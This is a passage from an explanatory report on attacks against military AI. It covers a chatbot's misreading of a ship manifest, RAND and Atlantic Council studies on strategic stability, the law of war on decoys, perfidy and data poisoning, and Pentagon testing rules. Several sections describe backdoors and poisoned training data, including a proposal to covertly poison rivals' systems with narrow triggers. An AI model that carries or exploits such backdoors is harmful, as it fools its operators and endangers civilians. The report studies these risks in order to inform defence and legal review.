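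Nothing in these accounts shows manipulation, and none of them says that the manifest or the intercepted signals were false. The error arose when the chatbot interpreted them, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls it a hallucination. *The Data Is the Target*, an article about corrupting data as a strategy, nevertheless uses the case to illustrate the risks of mixing military and open-source data. It also says that the components were bound for Iran, but according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN did not report a destination or what the cargo really was.

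All of this depends on four anonymous sources who spoke to one broadcaster, CNN. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and the network could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

The case is still relevant to manipulation because it shows how far a false finding can spread once it looks official. Commanders could not tell from the report's format that a chatbot had supplied the central claim. If someone had planted a forged shipping record for the chatbot to find, the analyst would have seen much the same thing on the screen. The false report could also have distorted later analysis if it had stayed in a database that other AI tools search.

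CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, several of them told CNN that young analysts in particular tend to trust these tools without questioning them enough. Agencies use different tools under different safety rules, and Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that there is no single standard for verifying the results. Human review worked, but late, and it is not clear what prompted the officials to look again.

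### RAND Europe on credibility, blame and nuclear command

Eleven days after the CNN story, RAND Europe published *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry that used five scenarios to examine how attacks on military AI could affect *strategic stability*. RAND's companion study, *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force, including by striking first or escalating.

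They concluded that British defence loses credibility with enemies and allies if its AI is weak or is merely perceived as weak. An opponent who believes it can blind a force's sensors has less reason to fear that force, even if the belief is wrong. An ally may hesitate to share data with a system it thinks someone has poisoned. A government can do little to correct either belief, because publishing its test results would help attackers.

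RAND Europe also finds that adversarial AI may shift the balance from defence towards offence, though this is the least certain of its conclusions. An attacker who can blind the other side's sensors for a few hours gains surprise, which favours striking first. But the same techniques would help a defender hide missile launchers or air-defence radars from an invader. Burdette and colleagues at RAND's US organisation, in work summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, expect AI to make finding things easier, but also expect better deception to keep the contest between hiding and finding open. On that view, the side with more to hide gains.

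The finding on attribution seems stronger, because it follows from what is known about neural networks. They fail for ordinary reasons, such as fog, new terrain or a software update, and a failure caused by an enemy can look identical. Suppose a force's detectors lose track of an opposing fleet ten times a year by accident and once a year because of an attack. The odds are then ten to one that any given failure is an accident. In a crisis, commanders may reasonably think an attack ten times as likely as usual, which would make the odds even. If they mistake an accident for an attack, they risk a needless war, and the opposite mistake gives the enemy time. Even if they were certain that someone had interfered, they would still have to work out who, and RAND Europe expects cheap and widely available tools to add non-state groups to the list of suspects.

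The gravest risk is to nuclear command and control, the sensors, links and procedures through which leaders detect an attack and give orders to nuclear forces. Some of the same satellites and communications serve conventional forces. An attacker trying to confuse only conventional forces could therefore disrupt nuclear warning by accident, and the victim might mistake this for preparation for a nuclear strike. The European Leadership Network similarly argues that although nuclear states are reluctant to put AI into critical nuclear functions, its wide use in conventional forces could still affect nuclear risk. The likelihood of such accidental disruption depends on which systems overlap, and governments keep that secret.

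RAND Europe wants governments to share incident information with allies, review each serious incident, keep fallback systems, and agree on red lines and communication channels with opponents. Incident reviews would be particularly useful because scenarios can show how a crisis might unfold, but not how often crises would occur.

### The case that little is new

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reached a calmer conclusion six months earlier in a study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, Kunertova (2026) argues that military AI brings no new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but that the consequences of an attack change once commanders depend on the systems.

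Kunertova drew on interviews and a closed workshop of policy experts and scholars. They thought the most likely attacks on military AI were blinding the sensors on surveillance platforms, spreading misinformation that does not fit any pattern the algorithms can recognise, damaging undersea cables, and spying on suppliers' laboratories. Most of these attacks are familiar, and none requires computing a perturbation. The experts also judged people to be the most vulnerable part of an AI system, ahead of data and algorithms, and computing hardware to be the least vulnerable. People fall for personalised phishing, have biases, and lose skills as they hand tasks to machines.

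On escalation, the workshop considered a fast and lethal attack on the Baltic region by AI-enabled drones. Participants preferred to respond with diplomacy and electronic warfare, then with conventional strikes, cyber operations or directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They thought it unacceptable to set off a nuclear explosion over NATO territory for its electromagnetic pulse. They also thought a state's response depends on the target, the damage and the casualties, and little on whether the attacker used AI. The case of the Chinese ship fits this reasoning, because the danger came from the boarding and would have been the same if a human analyst had misread the manifest.

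But the drone scenario began with an attack that everyone could see. It did not cover what leaders would do if their own sensors failed for unknown reasons, which is the situation that worries RAND Europe. Kunertova accepts that such situations are dangerous. She warns that speed and opacity leave more room for miscalculation, and that complex systems can break down in ways that make foreign interference hard to tell from an accident. The two studies therefore differ mainly over whether the danger deserves a category of its own.

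In the future Kunertova considers most plausible, armed forces manage these risks with disciplined cyber security and reliable power supplies. Those measures should work against intruders who alter files or steal model weights, but they offer no protection against a panel painted to fool the network, and little against a poisoned training image that is correctly labelled and comes from a trusted contributor. The best argument that part of this problem is new seems to be that nobody has yet removed blind spots from networks that have to interpret real scenes, whereas programmers can usually remove an ordinary software flaw once they find it.

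### What radar and electronic warfare suggest

Electronic warfare is a better comparison than computer security because it also works from outside the system, through the sensor. In July 1943, British bombers approaching Hamburg dropped strips of metal-coated paper that filled German radar screens with false echoes. The German air force lost track of much of the raid. It changed its tactics and equipment over the following months but kept using radar, despite knowing that the enemy could deceive it.

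Kunertova notes that jamming and spoofing require detailed knowledge of the enemy's waveforms and code. Similarly, the strongest attacks on neural networks require access to the model or something close to it. Both kinds of attack weaken with distance. Forces in Ukraine have also learned to operate despite jammed satellite navigation, and drones there can find their position by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. This supports Kunertova's advice that NATO keep secondary systems and rehearse using them.

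The comparison is weaker when it comes to warning, because an operator whose screen fills with false echoes knows something is wrong and can switch to another sensor or ask for help. When a vehicle is hidden, the screen looks normal and the operator has no reason to switch. Spoofing of navigation signals is a closer match, because a receiver that picks up false signals may report a wrong position without any alarm. Crews guard against this by checking the position against other instruments. The output of an image network needs the same independent check, made routinely, because a check made only after signs of trouble would come too late.

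Experience with radar also took decades to build, as operators learned what jamming looks like and forces practised under it. Few analysts can have had comparable practice with manipulated detections, and none of the automation bias experiments described here included such detections.

### When fear of manipulation does the damage

Commanders who have read about adversarial examples may start to distrust sound detections, and this distrust can do far more harm than the decoys themselves. Suppose a system issues 100 warnings a month, of which 90 are genuine. If an enemy adds ten decoys that each trigger a warning, 90 of the 110 warnings, or 82%, are still genuine. If commanders react by ignoring every second warning, they avoid acting on ten false ones but miss 45 real ones.

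Whether the response is foolish depends on how much harm each error does. In this example, ignoring half the warnings makes sense only if acting on a false one does more than 4.5 times as much harm as missing a real one. That could well be true of a strike on a building that may be a school. It is very unlikely to be true of a warning that missiles are heading for a crowded base, where a false alarm means some lost sleep and a few wasted interceptors. This is also a reason for caution about the Israeli experiment, since aversion that grows with the risk to civilians may be good judgment, and the abstract alone does not show how often it led people to reject correct advice.

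An opponent could exploit the fear of hidden manipulation with little effort. One well-publicised success, or even a plausible claim to have poisoned a training set, might lead a force to switch off a working detector. The force could not easily disprove the claim, because the available tests can rule out so little. RAND Europe's point about perceived vulnerability applies as much inside a force as outside it.

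*Black Box Warfare* found that features explaining the system's advice reduced aversion. Explanations might help a reviewer tell a reliable detection from a suspect one by showing, for example, that the network had responded to the ground around a vehicle. They could equally make people more willing to accept whatever the system reports, including a planted detection. Lower aversion is an improvement only if people become more willing to accept correct advice than incorrect advice. An experiment would have to include manipulated detections to test this.

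## What the law of war and military testing rules require

No treaty specifically covers adversarial examples or poisoned training data, so lawyers apply general rules, mainly those of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United Kingdom and most other NATO members are parties to the Protocol, but the United States is not. It accepts much of the same law as custom, and its own regulations require legal reviews of new weapons similar to those the Protocol requires.

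### Duties of the force that uses the sensor

Article 48 of the Protocol requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to direct operations only against military objectives. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not protected, and to choose weapons and targets to minimise civilian harm (Brehm, 2019, *Targeting people*). They must also call off an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military gain.

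Under these rules, some detector errors matter more than others. Missing a hidden tank may lose a battle but breaks no rule. Reporting a bus as a missile launcher can lead to an unlawful strike, and so can failing to detect civilians. If software misses 30 villagers sheltering beside an arms depot, the commander weighs the military value of the strike against an expected civilian toll of zero.

Lawyers judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time, so a hidden flaw is a difficult case. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, compares a backdoored system to soldiers whom an enemy has secretly taught to rush into any room with a red carpet. Their commander cannot know about the problem if the soldiers have never come across a red carpet. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), Kwik therefore limits the responsibility of the system's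 owner to manipulation the owner could foresee and identify. He adds that a force releasing badly poisoned systems could still be responsible for an indiscriminate attack.

A commander can know that a detector's developers tested it only on clean images, or that nobody can trace its training data, even without knowing which pattern will fool it. It seems fair to expect more from the organisation that bought the system than from the officer who uses it, because only the buyer could have asked the supplier for records. That changes after the first unexplained shooting, because the commander then knows that something is wrong, even if nobody knows the cause.

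Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances.

### Ruse or perfidy

Misleading an enemy is usually lawful. Article 37 permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false information. The stripes on Russian trucks would be a ruse under almost any interpretation. The same article prohibits *perfidy*, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely claiming the law's protection, for example by pretending to surrender or misusing the red cross.

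A painted pattern could make a detector overlook an armed truck or label it an ambulance. Either error would spare the truck from attack, but only the ambulance label exploits a legal protection. Kwik (2024) preferred to read Article 37's ban on perfidy as concerning the deception of humans, since a machine only executes its program. He thought the case for perfidy was stronger if the false label led a human operator to cancel a strike. Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, likewise argued that perfidy requires belief and trust, which software lacks.

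Both have since changed their position. In June 2026 they and Samuel White of the National University of Singapore published *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* in Articles of War, a law-of-war site run from the US Military Academy at West Point. They imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits medical identification codes. The defender's software holds its fire, and the convoy then launches armed drones that kill people. They call this perfidy, because the false signal made the defender's system treat the convoy as the law requires it to treat a medical one. If the law allowed the trick, the software that most reliably spared ambulances would be the easiest to exploit, and armed forces would have a reason to make their systems ignore protective signs.

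That argument from the rule's purpose is persuasive, but it is still an interpretation by three scholars, and it leaves the problem of proving intent. An attacker who runs a targeted attack with "ambulance" as the chosen label clearly means to abuse the protection. Kwik thinks intent would be harder to establish if the attack were untargeted and the attacker had no access to the enemy's system. That attacker may notice only that soldiers in certain sunglasses are never shot at, and not know that the software classifies them as Red Cross staff.

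### Who answers for a strike on civilians

Kwik's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Articles of War, 2024) opens with a hypothetical case in which an occupying army's automatic sentry guns kill dozens of villagers on their way home from market. Each victim was carrying a toy turtle that the army's opponent had printed with a pattern the guns' software mistook for a rifle. Kwik concludes that handing out the turtles was itself an attack on civilians, carried out through the occupying army's guns.

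He classifies other deceptions by what the deceiver wants and can foresee.

| Aim of the deception | Does it count as an attack by the deceiver? |
|---|---|
| Make the system fire on its own side | Yes |
| Make it fire on civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Make it waste its fire on anything else | Yes, if the deceiver can foresee injury or damage |
| Hide forces from it | Usually no, though a broad reading of "attack" could include it |
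| Make it less accurate in general | Depends on how foreseeable the harm is |

A deceiver must take constant care to spare civilians, whether or not the deception legally counts as an attack. If it does, the deceiver must also weigh the expected civilian harm and reduce it where feasible.

Kwik's scheme builds on the Oslo Manual, a 2020 restatement of the law by experts, which does not bind states. Under its Rule 45, a person who seizes control of a weapon becomes responsible for its use, to a degree that depends on how much control they have and for how long. The manual's commentary treats a person who interferes with a weapon as the attacker if they *intend* it to fire indiscriminately, but not if they merely foresee this. Kwik would treat them as the attacker in both cases, because the weapon's owner often cannot detect the manipulation and otherwise nobody would be taking precautions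 for civilians in the weapon's path.

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, responded to Kwik's research in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026). He sees a strong argument that a state becomes the attacker if it takes complete control of an enemy missile and uses it to cause harm. If the state merely deflects the missile, without aiming it at anything else, he finds it difficult to call this an attack, because the violence is still attributable to the side that fired. He calls these thoughts preliminary and expects many cases in between to be hard to decide.

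The two approaches could give different answers if a truck's painted stripes cause a drone's software to miss the truck and strike a bus behind it. This looks like deflection in Boothby's sense, so the drone's owner remains the only attacker. Under Kwik's scheme, the army that painted the truck might share the attacker's duties if it could foresee that the drone would hit a bus. Kwik's rule protects civilians better, but it would be hard to apply to ordinary camouflage, since any army that hides a target can expect some of the enemy's fire to land elsewhere.

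The drone's owner keeps its duties whoever counts as the attacker, because one side's violation does not release the other from its obligations. The owner would hold most of the evidence. Kwik notes that probably only the owner can analyse what went wrong, and recommends that owners keep proper records. But the owner also has an obvious motive to blame an enemy for what may have been an ordinary error.

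These rules are harder to apply to data poisoning because of its timing. White argues in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that poisoning happens mainly before a war, when the law of armed conflict does not yet apply, and that harm during a later war does not bring the earlier act under that law. Kwik adds that a poisoner often cannot foresee where or when the enemy will use the system. He regards backdoors as the form of tampering most likely to qualify as an attack, since the attacker chooses when to trigger them.

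Some military lawyers see an opportunity in this gap. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), Major Aaron Conti of the US Army proposes that the United States secretly poison rivals' military AI in peacetime. He would voluntarily apply the principles of distinction and proportionality by using triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. He concedes that a rival whose corrupted system killed civilians might blame the United States.

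Conti's safeguard depends on a trigger doing only what its designer planned. In the digit experiment by Clarke and colleagues, clean training data extended a trigger's effect to digits that nobody had poisoned. The test was small, but a rival would normally mix in clean data of its own, so a backdoor meant for tanks might also affect buses. The result also weakens Kwik's suggestion that a court could infer from the use of a backdoor that the attacker almost certainly wanted the outcome.

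### What testing rules demand

The main US rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Developers must make any AI in the weapon resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing, and testing must confirm that they can quickly reprogram it on new data. The directive's definition of failure includes decoys, spoofing and enemy infiltration of the supply chain, so a successful deception counts as a failure of the weapon. The directive sets no pass mark and leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to the Pentagon's research chief.

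Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. An altered version needs a new review if its algorithms or the expected countermeasures differ substantially from those considered in the earlier review. This rule is sensible, but it could delay the quick retraining a defender relies on after an attack. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

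Much AI sensing is outside these rules. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons, so it seems to exclude a detector that searches video from an unarmed drone. If a detector is part of a weapon that fires only at targets an operator has selected, the testing rules apply but the senior review does not. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software linking sensors to strikes should count as a weapon system in its own right.

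The directive is under revision. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed the 2023 text as the latest. On 5 June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing (Gallego, 2026). The update was still pending in July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

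Other changes favour speed. A memo that Hegseth signed in September 2026 calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of reviewers receiving the required information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Passive sensors will not face extensive review, and approvers must reuse earlier test results where commanders face the same threat. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Reviewers may be able to read a good set of test results in 10 days, but they cannot commission new tests against an adaptive opponent in that time.

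The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies Directive 3000.09 to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). For an October 2026 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Some projects were at an early stage, so this does not prove that monitoring will be missing.

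Britain, as a party to the Protocol, must review new weapons under Article 36. In 2024 its defence ministry also published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that is not limited to weapons. NATO's 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, includes a principle that members should test the safety, security and robustness of military AI throughout its life. Kwik lists the 2021 strategy among official documents that treat countermeasures against AI as a major concern. NATO leaves weapons reviews to its members, so the principle's effect depends on each government's tests.

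### A review board and a score of 96%

Suppose a board has to decide whether an armed drone may use a vehicle classifier. The developer reports that the classifier correctly labelled 960 of 1,000 untampered test pictures.

If the pictures are a fair sample, the classifier's accuracy on similar pictures is probably between about 95% and 97%. If an independent team collected them, the result also makes a general failure from bad training data unlikely. For the legal review, the result is evidence that the weapon can tell vehicles apart in at least some conditions.

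An average accuracy score can hide a serious fault. If 40 of 1,000 test pictures show ambulances and the classifier labels all of them military trucks, it can still score 96%. The score also doesn't measure how the classifier performs on altered vehicles, in unfamiliar terrain or when someone triggers a planted backdoor.

Kwik (2026), in *Risks to IHL Compliance*, a presentation to military lawyers, warns that reviewers of complicated technology can overlook important factors because legal norms are abstract. Turning each rule into a request for evidence would help.

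| Requirement | Evidence the board could request |
|---|---|
| Distinction, and risks to non-targets | Error rates for each class, with ambulances, buses and other civilian vehicles listed separately |
| Adaptive opponents | Trials by a team that knows the model, can paint or cover real vehicles, and may change its methods after each defence |
| Auditable data sources | Records of where the training data and any pretrained network came from |
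| Trained operators | Exercises that include manipulated detections, with a count of how many the operators accept |
| Timely correction | A timed demonstration of retraining and retesting after a successful attack |
| Monitoring in use | A plan for checking samples of what the software dismissed, and a named person who can suspend it |

If the classifier makes no errors in 300 independent adversarial trials, the board can be about 95% confident that its failure rate in trials of that kind is below 1%. That limit may not hold against an enemy, who will not pick attacks at random from the same set and will keep using any pattern that works. Finding an attack that fools the classifier therefore gives the board firmer information than finding none.

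Even complete answers would not prove that the model has no hidden trigger. The directive ties the standard of testing to the possible consequences of an unintended attack, so the board could reasonably accept the same evidence for one use and reject it for another. It might approve the classifier for flagging vehicles for an analyst to check, but not for choosing targets on a road that ambulances use.
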